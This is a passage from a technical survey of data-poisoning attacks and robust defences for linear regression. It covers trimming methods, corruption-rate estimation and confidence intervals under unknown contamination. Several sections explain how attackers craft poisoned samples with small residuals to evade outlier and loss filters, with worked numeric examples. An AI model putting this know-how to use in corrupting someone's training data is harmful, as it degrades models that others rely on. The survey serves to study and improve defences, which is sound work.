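The maximum rate also matters. Müller and colleagues write that it can be arbitrarily large without affecting the result, but that holds only if the number of candidates grows with it. With a maximum of 50%, six candidates are ten percentage points apart, and the rule would choose 20% in the example with four poisoned samples. If the maximum is below the true rate, TRIM never removes all the poisoned samples and the search cannot find the right value.

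The kink exists only if poisoned samples have much larger residuals than clean ones, and an attacker who knows the threshold can avoid creating a kink. If each step removes 2% of the samples, poisoned samples with residuals below about 0.22 change the MSE by less than 0.001 per step, so iTrim stops immediately and leaves most of them in. Each of these samples does less damage, but the attacker can add more of them or concentrate them on a small group of clean samples.

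The residuals can also mislead a defender without any such planning. In a simulated example with one feature, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned samples, and it still began to miss some of them at a poisoning rate of about 24%. They suggest that the poisoned samples had pulled the model so far that clean samples had errors as large as the poisoned ones. iTrim would fail in the same situation, because TRIM no longer removes the right samples even when it runs at the right rate.

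A more extreme case comes from databases, where a learned index uses regression to predict a key's position in a sorted list. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) reports that adding 4% false keys raised the MSE by up to ten times, even though the false keys sat next to real ones and were not outliers. Each added key also shifts the position of every larger key, so the attacker changes the recorded values of clean samples. Residuals therefore give a trimming defence little basis for separating false keys from real ones, whatever corruption rate the defender assumes.

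### Proda: many small starting groups

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, object that TRIM can take exponential time in the worst case. Their defence, Proda, runs for a number of rounds fixed in advance. It fits models to many small groups of samples in the hope that at least one group is entirely clean. If the poisoning rate is ε, a random group of g samples is clean with a probability of about (1 − ε)^g. The probability that none of B groups is clean is then

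(1 − (1 − ε)^g)^B.

Proda works as follows:

1. Choose B large enough to bring this probability down to a small value, by default 0.00001.
2. Draw B random groups of g samples and fit a linear model to each.
3. For each model, find the n samples closest to it, where n is the number of clean samples that the assumed rate implies.
4. Refit the model to those n samples and record the MSE on them.
5. Return the set of n samples with the lowest MSE.

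The defender has to supply the group size, the acceptable probability of failure and the poisoning rate. The rate is used to set both the number of groups and the number of samples to keep. Overestimating it only adds computing time when setting the number of groups, but discards clean data when setting the number of samples to keep.

Proda's groups must each be larger than the number of features, and the number of groups it needs grows very quickly with their size. It therefore has the same problem with many features as restarting TRIM. At an ε of 20%, Proda needs 38 groups of six, but about 807,000 groups of 50. Wen and colleagues, citing computational limits, tested it on only the first three to eight features of each dataset.

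They recommend that a defender who does not know the rate assume 20%, which they regard as the highest realistic value. They also suggest that when someone submits a batch of new data to an existing model, the defender can treat the whole batch as suspect and use its size as the rate. This gives a real upper limit if the older data are clean.

Proda's reported errors seem to support overestimating the poisoning rate, but they appear to cover only the samples that Proda kept. With a true rate of 4% and an assumed rate of 20%, its MSE on house prices was 0.002, compared with 0.03 for clean data. On the bike-rental data, a model trained on clean data had an MSE of 0.015, while Proda's was around 10⁻¹⁹. No linear model could fit all the clean data that closely, so Proda's figure must leave out the samples that fit badly. An error measured this way falls as the defender discards more samples,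 and it cannot reveal the harm that Müller and colleagues found on separate test data.

The results for underestimating the poisoning rate are more informative, because the error rose despite this favourable measure. With a true rate of 20% and an assumed rate of 10%, the MSE was 1.8 to 4.5 times the clean-data MSE across all four datasets, though still lower than with no defence. Here m exceeds n and the defender must keep some poisoned samples.

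Even with the correct rate, Proda guarantees only that one of its groups is probably clean, and it may not select the model that started from that group. In the example where an attacker adds 20 samples at (1,0) to the 80 at (0,0), the flat line has the lowest MSE, so Proda would return it.

### Estimating the corruption from the residuals

Zhang and colleagues estimate the corrupted share anew each time they refit the model. Their algorithm, RHCT, starts with a least-squares fit to all N samples and sorts the absolute residuals from smallest to largest. Write r(k) for the k-th smallest. For each possible number of clean samples k, it computes the score

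[(r(k) + 1)/k] ÷ [(r(N) − r(k))/(N − k)].

The first bracket is roughly the average slope of the sorted residuals up to k, and the second is the average slope after k. The score is low when the residuals rise slowly up to k and steeply afterwards. RHCT selects the k with the lowest score among those that pass a check, keeps the k samples with the smallest residuals, refits the model, and repeats until the residuals settle.

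The check draws a straight line from zero through a typical small residual and extends it to k. It rejects k if r(k) is more than twice the line's value at k. If no k passes, RHCT keeps half of the samples.

In one example, seven clean samples have residuals of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.7, and three corrupted ones have residuals of 5, 8 and 10. The score is 0.11 for k = 6, 0.08 for k = 7, 0.30 for k = 8 and 0.50 for k = 9, and RHCT correctly keeps seven samples. If the corrupted residuals are instead 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the lowest score is at k = 9, which also passes the check, so RHCT keeps two corrupted samples.

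A faster version, RACT, skips the scores and searches for the largest k that passes the check. On the rental prices with 40% corrupted, RHCT and RACT both had an error of about 8.0 in New York. In Los Angeles, their errors were 16.4 and 15.9, respectively. Both methods came close to TORRENT given the true rate and did far better than TORRENT given a poor guess. In simulations with 1,000 samples, 100 features and 40% corrupted, RACT identified the clean samples about as accurately as TORRENT given the true rate.

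All these tests used random errors, not errors chosen to mislead the model, so the results are better evidence about faulty records than about attacks. In the simulations, Zhang and colleagues added errors of up to five times the largest clean value. For the rental prices, they changed each corrupted price by up to half its value.

RHCT needs no corruption rate, but it does need a clean majority, genuine features and a visible jump in the residuals. Unlike iTrim and Proda, it comes with a proof that the coefficients converge to the true ones when the clean data contain no noise. The proof uses the same kind of condition on the spread of the features as TORRENT's, but makes it stricter by a factor of

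√(1 + 128(1 − c)/(2c − 1)),

where c is the clean share. This factor is about 4 when 10% of the samples are corrupted and 16 when 40% are. The defender no longer has to enter the corrupted share, but the guarantee still depends on it, and on features that only the clean data could confirm are spread out enough.

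## What theory allows when the poisoning rate is unknown

Methods such as iTrim and RHCT estimate from the residuals how many samples are poisoned, and an attacker can mislead them. In general, the data do not determine the poisoning rate. If an attacker submits samples drawn from the clean distribution, a dataset with a poisoning rate of 20% looks exactly like one with a rate of zero. That attack does no harm, so a defender can aim for a regression estimate about as accurate as it would be if the rate were known, which is a more modest goal than finding the rate.

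Theorists have largely achieved that aim, but they have found it much harder, and in many cases impossible, to tell the defender how accurate the estimate is.

### Comparing the answers at several assumed rates

Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, start from any robust algorithm that takes an assumed poisoning rate b. If b is at least the true rate ε, the algorithm's error is at most f(b), a known function that grows with b. If b is below ε, the error can be arbitrarily large. Lowering b therefore tightens the bound but risks putting b below ε.

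Their method runs the algorithm at several assumed poisoning rates. It then selects the lowest rate whose answer agrees with the answers at all higher rates. Two answers agree if the distance between them is no more than the sum of their error bounds. This is a form of Lepski's method, which statisticians have used since the early 1990s to choose other unknown settings.

Suppose a defender is estimating a mean, the error bound is f(b) = b, and four runs give the following answers.

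| Assumed rate b | Answer | Where the true mean lies if b is high enough | Agrees with all higher rates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 1.9 to 2.7 | Yes, there are none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 to 2.3 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 2.05 | 1.95 to 2.15 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 2.95 to 3.05 | No |

The answer at 0.1 differs by 0.05 from the answer at 0.2, where the bounds allow 0.3, and by 0.25 from the answer at 0.4, where they allow 0.5. The answers at 0.05 and 0.1 differ by 0.95, but the bounds allow only 0.15. The method therefore selects the answer at 0.1, which is 2.05.

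Let a be the lowest rate tried that is at least ε. The selected answer is never further than 3f(a) from the truth:

1. At a and at every higher rate, the algorithm's bound holds. The answer at a is within f(a) of the truth and the answer at any higher rate b is within f(b) of it, so the two differ by at most f(a) + f(b). The rate a therefore passes the test.
2. The method selects the lowest rate that passes, so the selected rate s is at most a.
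3. If s is below a, it passed the test against a, so the two answers differ by at most f(s) + f(a), which is at most 2f(a). The answer at a is within f(a) of the truth, which makes 3f(a) in total.

The selected rate can be lower than the true one. If ε is 0.15 in the example, the run at 0.1 had no guarantee of its own, and an attacker may have distorted its answer. But that answer had to be within 0.3 of the answer at 0.2. Since the answer at 0.2 is within 0.2 of the truth, the error is at most 0.5.

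Jain and colleagues can reduce the factor from 3 to 2 by finding a point within the error bounds of all the answers from some rate upwards. In the example, any value from 1.95 to 2.15 would do. Finding such a point can be hard in many dimensions, whereas the original method needs only the distances between pairs of answers.

In general, no method can guarantee an error below 2 times the smallest error bound that holds. Suppose two runs have error bounds of 1 and 0.01 and give the answers 0 and 1.01. The truth could be 1, if both bounds hold, or −1, if only the looser one does. To guarantee an error of at most c times the smallest bound that holds, an estimate must lie within 0.01c of 1 and within c of −1. Those values are 2 apart, so c must be at least 2/1.01, or about 1.98.

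The defender must also choose which rates to try. Dividing the rate by 1.1 each time takes about 66 runs to go from 50% down to 0.1%, and keeps a at most 10% above ε. With f(b) = b, the guarantee is then 3.3ε, but it stops shrinking once ε is below the lowest rate tried. Halving the rate each time takes only about ten runs but weakens the guarantee to 6ε.

### The error bound itself must be known

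To use the method, the defender must know the function f, including its constants and the noise level, instead of ε. If the defender in the example had believed that f(b) = 10b, all four answers would have agreed and the method would have selected 3.0. If the defender had believed that f(b) = b/10, almost none would have agreed, and the method would have fallen back on 2.3, the answer at the highest rate.

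When the error bound depends on an unknown quantity, that quantity can sometimes be estimated from the data. Jain and colleagues consider a random network in which any two nodes are linked with probability p, and an attacker controls all the links of some nodes. The error bound for estimating p depends on p itself, so they first run the algorithm at the highest tolerable corruption rate to get a rough value of p, insert that value into the bound, and then apply the selection method. Except in extreme cases, using the rough value adds almost nothing to the error.

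A defender can also supply the noise level instead of the poisoning rate. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions* (Deshmukh, Liu and Veeravalli, 2021) takes this approach under strong contamination. If replacing a fraction ε of the samples shifts the mean by a distance δ, it must also raise the variance in that direction by an amount on the order of δ²/ε. For example, 1% of the samples can shift the mean by 1 only by adding about 100 to the variance. The defender therefore looks for the smallest set of samples whose removal brings the variance in every direction below a multiple of σ², where σ² is a known upper limit on the variance of clean data.

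Searching every set is infeasible, so Deshmukh and colleagues give each sample a weight between 0 and 1 and adjust the weights step by step. Their algorithm has an error of the order of σ√ε, the best possible for this problem, and tolerates poisoning rates of up to about 29%. The defender has to supply σ but not ε, much as Sever's theorem requires a limit on the variance of the gradients.

### When neither the rate nor the noise level is known

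Jain and colleagues prove that a defender cannot in general do without both. Suppose that 90% of the samples are 0 and 10% are 21. There are two ways to explain them:

- The data are clean, and the true distribution produces 21 a tenth of the time. The mean is 2.1 and ε is 0.
- The true distribution always produces 0, and an attacker added the 21s. The mean is 0, σ is 0 and ε is 10%.

A defender who knows either ε or σ can tell the two explanations apart and achieve an error of the order of σ√ε. This product is zero under both explanations because either σ or ε is zero in each. A method that matched this error without knowing either number would therefore have to be almost exactly right in both cases. Even with an extra error of 1 allowed, its answer would have to be both at least 1.1 and at most 1, which is impossible. The attacker can widen this gap without limit by replacing 21 with a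 larger number.

The example works because it allows any clean distribution with a finite variance. If the clean data follow a bell curve, that assumption takes the place of the missing number, and the defender can estimate both the mean and the noise level from the middle of the data. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, point to the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the samples from their own median. Multiplied by a known constant, it gives σ to within a relative error of order 1/√n + ε, where n is the total number of samples here and in the following results.

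### How far this extends to regression

Jain and colleagues prove their result for estimating distributions and their parameters, and leave regression as an open question. However, their proof needs only a distance between estimates and an error bound that holds at every assumed rate from the true rate ε upwards, so it also applies to any regression algorithm with such a bound on its coefficients. Luo and Gao say that Lepski's method makes robust estimation possible in most settings without knowing the poisoning rate.

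A suitable bound is hard to find. The defender needs a number to decide whether two answers agree, but many theorems give the error only up to an unspecified constant. The bound usually includes σ as well. If it limits the prediction error on clean data rather than the distance between coefficients, the defender also needs the covariance of the clean features to compare two models.

TRIM does not qualify, because its theorem limits the error only on some unidentified part of the clean data and allows models with very different coefficients. TORRENT has a bound on the coefficients, but for Gaussian features its proof covers assumed rates only up to 1.5%. The highest rate tried would therefore have to be 1.5%, and the method fails if the true rate is higher.

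Some regression estimators do not require the poisoning rate, including Gao's estimator under Huber contamination and median regression when the attacker can change only the recorded values. In these models, not knowing the rate reduces the defender's accuracy by at most a constant factor.

### An accurate answer of unknown accuracy

The defender in the first example selected 2.05. If the poisoning rate is at most 10%, the true mean is within 0.1 of that value. If the rate is 35%, the true mean could be 2.7. The method's guarantee of 3f(a) depends on the true rate, so the defender knows that the estimate is about as good as the data allow, but not how far it could be from the true mean.

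A confidence interval is the usual way to express such uncertainty. A 95% interval is a range, calculated from the data, that contains the true value in at least 95% of datasets. For n clean samples from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, it reaches 1.96/√n on either side of the average. If a known share ε is poisoned, Luo and Gao give a simple alternative for small ε, an interval that reaches

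2.57 × (1.36/√n + ε)

on either side of the median. The median can be calculated without ε, but its interval cannot.

When the rate is unknown, the interval has to contain the true mean 95% of the time for every possible rate and every attack. Luo and Gao assume that the rate is at most 5% and establish how the length of the shortest such interval scales:

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)), compared with 1/√n + ε when the rate is known.

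With 10,000 samples and no corruption, this is about 0.33 compared with 0.01, ignoring constants. Halving the 0.01 takes 40,000 samples, while halving the 0.33 takes 10¹⁶.

Their interval uses the tails of the data. If the true mean were much higher than it appears, more samples would lie far to the right. An attacker who can only add samples cannot remove these, so a shortage of samples in the right tail gives an upper limit on the mean. The left tail gives a lower limit in the same way. The defender calculates these limits at many distances from the centre and keeps the tightest. None of the calculations uses ε, yet the interval becomes shorter when there is less corruption.

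The constants matter a great deal in practice. The table applies the published formulas to clean data with a standard deviation of 1.

| 95% interval | What the defender must know | Reach on either side, 10,000 samples | Reach, a trillion samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval around the average | The data are clean | 0.02 | 0.000002 |
| Interval around the median, with ε set to 5% | The rate is at most 5% | 0.16 | 0.13 |
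| Interval by Luo and Gao | The rate is at most 5% | 0.62 | 0.28 |

The interval around the median never shrinks below 0.13, while Luo and Gao's shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. But theirs would become the narrower of the two only at around 10⁴⁸ samples. They designed it to shrink at the best possible rate and did not try to optimise the constants. At any realistic dataset size, a defender who is sure that at most 5% of the samples are poisoned does better to assume the full 5% and use the interval around the median.

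A tighter upper limit on the poisoning rate helps more. Luo and Gao show that if the defender knows the rate is at most 1/√n, which is 1% for 10,000 samples, not knowing its exact value lengthens the confidence intervals by at most a constant factor. The limit can be as high as 49%, but the intervals are then longer. Every version needs some limit below one half, so the defender still has to supply a rough upper bound, though not the rate itself. Certificates for single predictions instead calculate how much corruption a prediction can withstand.

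### Why clean data do not help

A defender who does not know the poisoning rate can remain very uncertain even when the data are clean. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) explains why with a simple example. Suppose each sample is 0 or 1, and 10% of them are 1. The data could be clean, with a true probability of 0.1. The true probability could also be 0, with all the 1s added by an attacker. A defender who cannot rule out a poisoning rate of 10% must report an interval that contains both 0 and 0.1, however many samples there are.

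The result depends on the data. If every sample is 0, an attack with a rate below one half could not plausibly have produced them from a probability of 1s much above 0, because the attacker could not have removed all the 1s. With 10,000 zeros, the interval from 0 to 0.0015 is valid at the 95% level even if nothing more is known about the rate.

For a normal distribution, the attacker can hide a shift in the mean almost perfectly. Suppose the true mean is 0.007 and 5% of the samples are poisoned. The attacker can choose the poisoned samples so that the whole dataset follows a normal distribution with mean 0 up to a value of about 7.3. Beyond that point, there are more clean samples than a mean of 0 would produce, and the attacker cannot remove any. But only about one sample in eight trillion lies that far out, so a dataset of a trillion samples will probably contain none.

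A defender with a trillion clean samples and a true mean of 0 sees the same data. The ordinary interval would extend two millionths on either side, but an interval that allows for a 5% poisoning rate must usually also contain 0.007. More data help only by revealing more of the far tail, and a normal distribution's tail is so thin that this takes enormous datasets.

With heavier tails, poisoned data can be indistinguishable from clean data. The Laplace distribution, for example, has a sharp peak and a density that falls off exponentially on both sides. An attacker who poisons 5% of the samples can shift its mean by up to 0.051 undetectably. Luo and Gao conclude that the defender's interval would therefore not shrink to zero even with unlimited clean Laplace samples. The interval can shrink when the tails end abruptly. If each clean value is the average of three uniform random numbers, the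 interval on clean data shrinks as n^(−1/3).

When the rate is known, the optimal length is 1/√n + ε for all three distributions, up to constants. The exact shape of the tails matters only when the defender does not know the rate, and that shape is the hardest part of the clean distribution to learn from poisoned data.

### Small changes in the assumptions

The result for normal data also assumes that the defender knows the noise level σ exactly and that the attacker can only add samples. Luo and Gao show that the interval stops shrinking if either assumption fails. Knowing σ to within a factor of two is not enough. But a defender who knows the poisoning rate ε to within a factor of two can estimate σ well enough from the data.

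If the attacker can also remove samples, the tails no longer show signs of poisoning. At a poisoning rate of 5%, such an attacker can turn a normal distribution with mean 0 into an exactly normal distribution with mean 0.125.

*Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) studies a weaker attacker, who can choose what the defender measures but cannot interfere with the measurement. In a sequencing experiment, for example, cells of the wrong type may get into the sample, but the instruments measure every cell with the same kind of random error. This error also blurs the outliers, which makes a shift harder to disguise.

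The table shows how the length of the best interval changes with the number of samples, n, when the data are clean but the defender does not know this. The ordinary interval for data known to be clean shrinks as n^(−1/2).

| What the attacker might have done | Noise level | Length of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Added any samples | Known | 1/√(log n) |
| Added any samples | Unknown | Does not shrink |
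| Added and removed samples | Known | Does not shrink |
| Added samples that carry the usual measurement error | Known | n^(−1/4) |
| Added samples that carry the usual measurement error | Unknown | No shorter than n^(−1/8) |

In every row, the defender can still estimate the mean about as accurately as if the rate were known. For 10,000 samples, the interval length is 0.1 in the fourth row and at least 0.32 in the fifth, again ignoring constants. Wang and colleagues also prove that an interval valid against arbitrary added samples cannot achieve the shorter length even when the attacker turns out to be the weaker one, so the defender has to decide beforehand whether to trust the measurements.

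In the random network that Jain and colleagues studied, one can again estimate a value without knowing how accurate the estimate is. They can estimate the link probability without knowing how many nodes the attacker controls, but Cho and colleagues prove that, without this knowledge, no valid interval can become shorter as the number of controlled nodes falls.

### Many dimensions

Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, extend the result to the mean of d features, which are independent and normal with variance 1. They replace the interval with a region that must contain the true mean, and again assume that the poisoning rate is at most 5%. The diameter of the best region is of the order of

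1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε)).

Adding features therefore does not make the problem much harder in principle. However, to construct this region, the defender applies the one-dimensional limits in every direction, which takes time exponential in d.

They also give evidence that no fast method comes close. To reach a diameter of 1/√m, a statistical-query algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or averages so precise that they require a number of samples equal to d raised to a power proportional to m. Halving the diameter multiplies the exponent by four, so if 100 features required 10⁴ samples at one diameter, they would require 10¹⁶ at half that diameter. Mean estimation has no such barrier, since fast algorithms reach the optimal error without knowing ε.

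Diakonikolas and colleagues match this limit with an algorithm of their own:

1. Use part of the data to compute a robust estimate of the mean.
2. For each of a series of candidate rates, check whether the remaining samples can be reweighted so that their averages, squares and higher powers match those of a normal distribution centred on the estimate. A low candidate rate allows little reweighting and requires more of the powers to match.
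3. Take the lowest candidate rate that passes, and return a ball around the estimate whose radius depends on that rate.

The candidate rate in step 3 measures how much of the data the defender would have to discount for the estimate to be exactly right, and this amount limits the estimate's error. It is not an estimate of ε. The algorithm settles a theoretical question, but nobody could run it to useful accuracy, because with the paper's constants, a radius below 1 (one standard deviation of a single feature) would take more than d⁴⁸⁰ samples.

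### Intervals for regression coefficients

After these results, one would expect regression to be at least as difficult. But Xie, Gao and Lafferty (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination*, found that under oblivious contamination, not knowing the rate costs nothing beyond a constant factor. Their interval for a single coefficient has a length of the order of

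1/(√n · (1 − ε)),

which is the best possible even when ε is known.

With one feature x and no intercept, the defender tries each candidate slope, multiplies the sign of every sample's residual by that sample's x, and averages the results. At the true slope, the residuals are the errors, which are unrelated to x. Positive and negative values of x therefore cancel out and the average is close to zero, however large or lopsided the errors are. If x follows a standard normal distribution, the average stays within 1.96/√n of zero at least 95% of the time. The interval consists of all slopes whose average is within this bound.

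The defender can compute the interval without knowing the poisoning rate ε, because the threshold of 1.96/√n does not depend on it, but the interval widens as the rate rises. When the candidate slope moves away from the truth by a small amount r, the average changes by at least about 0.8(1 − ε)r, because the clean samples contribute to the change even if the corrupted ones do not. With 10,000 samples and noise of standard deviation 1, the interval reaches about 0.025 on either side if the data are clean, and at most about 0.05 if half the values are corrupted. At a rate of 90%, it could reach 0.25.

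Outliers don't cancel this way when estimating a mean, because an attacker can put them all on one side and there is no x to balance them.

With several features, Xie and colleagues first remove from the feature of interest whatever the other features can predict. They then estimate the other features' effect on the recorded values by Huber regression, subtract it, and use a smoothed version of the sign. Their theorem requires n to be large compared with d²/(1 − ε)⁴, which is 250,000 for 20 features and a rate of 80%. But in simulations with 20 features, the intervals contained the true coefficient at least 95% of the time with only 200 or 1,000 samples, at rates of up to 80%. A standard resampling method gave intervals of similar length but missed the true coefficient slightly too often, and took 25 to 180 times as long.

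They also tried the method on house prices in Boston. With ordinary least squares, 8 of 11 features had a statistically significant effect, compared with 6 under their method. The method lost some power when they corrupted about 10% of the prices with huge random errors. It then found 4 significant effects, all of which had been significant before.

Xie and colleagues show that this success depends on both halves of the oblivious assumption. If the attacker can change the features too, a clean dataset with a slope of 0 can be identical to one with a slope of 0.01 and a poisoning rate of one third. If the attacker can change only the recorded values but can use the features to decide how, a clean dataset with a slope of 0 can be identical to one with a slope of 0.07 and a poisoning rate of 40%. A defender who cannot rule out such rates must include both slopes in the interval, however large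 the dataset.

Both constructions also make the clean noise 1% smaller in the poisoned dataset, so they do not apply to the few defenders who know the noise level exactly. Deliberate attacks such as Flip usually fall outside the oblivious model, so the intervals that shrink even when the rate is unknown protect against errors from faulty instruments and careless record-keeping, but not against most poisoning.

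## Poisoned samples that resemble clean ones

TRIM, iTrim and Proda discard the samples with the largest residuals, and Sever discards those with the largest gradients in a common direction. All four assume that poisoned samples stand out under a model fitted to the poisoned data. An attacker can defeat this assumption by making each poisoned sample only slightly wrong. Adding many poisoned samples also works, because the fitted model moves towards them and the clean samples then have the large residuals.

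### Filters that an attacker can shift

The problem appeared early in research on classifiers. Steinhardt and colleagues compared fixed filters, which the poisoned data cannot influence, with data-dependent filters, which the defender computes from the data to be cleaned. A list of permitted words for documents is an example of a fixed filter. In their experiments, the fixed filter used the true class centres, while the data-dependent filter estimated them from the poisoned data. Both removed samples too far from their own class centre, either in overall distance or along the line joining the two centres.

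The worst case is much easier to calculate for a fixed filter. For any given model, the most harmful sample that can pass is the one with the highest loss, and the attacker can repeat it. The resulting bound is still approximate, as explained earlier. With a data-dependent filter, each poisoned sample changes the rule for all the others, so the calculation must consider them jointly, and the bound may be well above what any attacker can achieve.

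The table shows the share of test images misclassified when the attacker could add poisoned samples up to 30% of the clean ones.

| Task | No attack | Fixed filter, worst attack tried | Fixed filter, bound for all attacks | Data-dependent filter, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 1% | At most 4% | 7% | 40% |
| Dogs and fish | 1% | At most 4% | 10% | 22% |

In the attack on the handwritten digits, nearly all the poisoned samples were at one location. They moved the estimated centre of their class and tilted the line between the centres, so that the data-dependent filter accepted a location far outside its original limits. This takes many poisoned samples, and the filter still protected both datasets when the attacker added 5% or less.

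A fixed filtering rule does not always help. On a set of film reviews, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23% even though the defender knew the true class centres. The data had 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant to whether a review was positive, so a poisoned review could raise the error while staying within the rule's limits.

The regression defences are all data-dependent in this sense. They fit a model to the poisoned data and use that model to decide which samples look wrong.

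### Evading five filters at once

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to pass five common filters. Three of the filters remove samples that are far from the centre of their class, far from that centre along the line between the class centres, or far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. The fourth removes samples that lie outside the low-dimensional subspace containing most of the data. The fifth removes samples with a high loss under a model trained on all the data. A high loss in classification corresponds to a large residual in regression.

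The defender discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class, and the attacker added only 3%. The error still rose from 3% to 24% on a set of spam emails and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews. The existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried could not get past these filters, so a defender who tested only against those attacks would have thought the filters worked.

The attack clusters its samples closely, so each has near neighbours and none looks isolated. To evade the loss filter, the attacker first chooses a bad model that still fits most of the clean data, then adds only samples that fit that model well. If the attack succeeds, the defender learns something close to the bad model, under which the poisoned samples have a low loss. With the loss filter in place, choosing samples this way raised the error on the spam data from 10.0% to 23.7%.

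The loss filter was also the hardest to evade when the attacker misjudged the defender's model. If the defender used a different loss function or trained with a single pass over the data, the loss filter greatly reduced the damage, while the other four did not. An attacker can compensate by choosing samples with a lower loss. When the defender filtered by distance from the class centres, a stronger penalty on large coefficients generally increased the damage, because it made the model less able to fit the clean and poisoned samples together.

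Koh and colleagues doubt that better outlier detection would solve the problem. Even a defender with a perfect model of the clean distribution can reject only implausible samples. Many individually plausible samples can still shift an average if they all err in the same direction.

### A small error in each sample

In regression, the attacker can set a sample's recorded y value to any number, and so can easily control the size of its residual. Suppose 800 clean samples follow y = 2x plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and x has a standard normal distribution. The attacker adds 100 samples at x = 2 with y = 3, and 100 at x = −2 with y = −3. Each added sample is off the true line by 1, and about a third of the clean samples are off by more.

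Least squares through the origin now gives a slope of about 1.75. The poisoned samples have residuals of only 0.5, while half of the clean samples have residuals above 0.7. If the defender gives TRIM the correct number of clean samples, it discards 200 samples, all of them clean. These samples have the largest residuals, so each refit without them tilts the line further, and TRIM converges to a slope of about 1.61. The MSE on clean data is 1.06 without a defence and 1.15 with TRIM.

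Even if TRIM started from the true line, it would keep every sample within about 1.15 of that line, including all the poisoned ones. Sever has a similar problem. Each poisoned sample has a gradient of size 1, and about a fifth of the clean samples have larger gradients, so Sever removes those first.

Some of this damage is unavoidable, since no method can guarantee an error much below σε, which is 0.2 here. But TRIM increased the error in the slope from 0.25 to 0.39. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation where they only capped the values of the poisoned samples. TRIM rejected several clean samples and no poisoned ones, and its line was further from the correct one than the undefended line.

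### Weighing damage against detection

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that a real attacker wants to avoid detection, because a defender who notices the attack may throw away the whole dataset. Their attacker therefore chooses poisoned samples that maximise

ω × damage − (1 − ω) × detectability,

where the weight ω lies between 0 and 1. (They call it α, but it has nothing to do with the poison-to-clean ratio.) Damage is the poisoned model's MSE on clean validation data. Detectability is the product of two errors of the poisoned samples, one measured from the clean model's line shifted up by σ and the other from the same line shifted down by σ. Here σ is the standard deviation of the clean residuals. Both terms are rescaled so that neither swamps the other.

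For a single poisoned sample at a distance e from the clean line, detectability is proportional to (e² − σ²)². This expression equals σ⁴ on the line, 0 at a distance of σ, 9σ⁴ at 2σ and 64σ⁴ at 3σ. The least detectable samples are therefore about as far from the line as an ordinary clean sample, like those in the example above. The formula does not account for how unusual the features are, although they must stay within a permitted range.

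At ω = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and at ω = 0.1 almost only about avoiding detection. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the attack on four datasets, which cover loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances and have 253 to 9,868 training samples each. They attacked linear regression on all four datasets and small neural networks on the loan and heart disease data, replacing up to 45% of the clean samples with poisoned ones. They compared the test error under TRIM, Huber regression and Sever with the error without a defence, averaging over ten random splits of the data.

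### Defences that do worse than none

Without a defence, the error was lower for smaller values of ω, so hiding the poisoned samples reduces the damage they do. But the defences lost more of their effectiveness. At ω = 0.1, most of them made the linear models' predictions worse than no defence did. Huber regression performed poorly at every value of ω on every dataset except the appliances one. Even at ω = 1, where the attacker made no attempt to hide, some defences helped only at low poisoning rates, such as below 15%, and did harm at higher rates. Neural networks were no easier to protect, and on the loan data the defences generally did worse for them than for linear regression.

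The negative results at ω = 0.1 need careful interpretation because the attack does less damage there, so a defence has less to gain and a modest increase in error can look large as a percentage. The fixed rejection rate of 40% may also have reduced the accuracy of TRIM and Sever, but it does not explain the results for Huber regression, which rejects no samples.

### When the poison sets the standard

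That problem does not affect the simulation in which TRIM began to miss poisoned samples at a rate of about 24%, because TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned samples. A simple calculation supports Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' explanation that the poisoned samples had pulled the model towards themselves.

In their simulation, the clean features were spread evenly between −5 and 5. Suppose the attacker puts all the poisoned samples at the two ends of this range, at a vertical distance D from the clean line, and ignore the noise. The fitted line passes the ends at some distance h from the clean line, so a clean sample there has a residual of h and a poisoned one has a residual of D − h. Least squares balances the pull of the two groups, where each sample's pull is its residual times its feature. The average squared feature of the clean samples is a third of the squared distance to the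 ends, which gives

h / (D − h) = 3α.

| Poisoning rate ε | Poison-to-clean ratio α | Residual of a clean sample at the end, relative to a poisoned one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 0.33 |
| 20% | 25% | 0.75 |
| 25% | 33% | 1 |
| 30% | 43% | 1.29 |
| 40% | 67% | 2 |

Below 25%, every poisoned sample has a larger residual than every clean one, so TRIM removes exactly the poisoned samples in its first round. Above 25%, it first discards clean samples from the ends of the range, which could have corrected the slope. The close match with 24% is partly luck, since the simulated data were noisy and the poisoned samples may not have been exactly at the ends.

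The result does not depend on the distance D. Very wrong values also pull the line further, so their residuals make them no easier to detect than moderately wrong ones. TRIM fails in this example at an ε of 30%, well below the theoretical limit of one half, even though the clean data form a perfect line and the defender knows the number of poisoned samples. The paper's own defence, BayesClean, still removed the poisoned samples at that rate in the simulation.

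### How realistic is this attacker?

The attacker in these experiments knows the training data, the features and the model, but not the defence. This makes the results more worrying, because the same poisoned samples defeated several defences without being designed against any particular one. An attacker who knew the defence, like the one in the study by Koh and colleagues, could probably do more damage.

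An attacker is unlikely to know all the training data, but to stay hidden they mainly need to know the regression line for the clean data and the usual size of the residuals, and they could estimate both from similar data. The attacks of Jagielski and colleagues lost little of their effect when designed on substitute data, though they were not designed to stay hidden.

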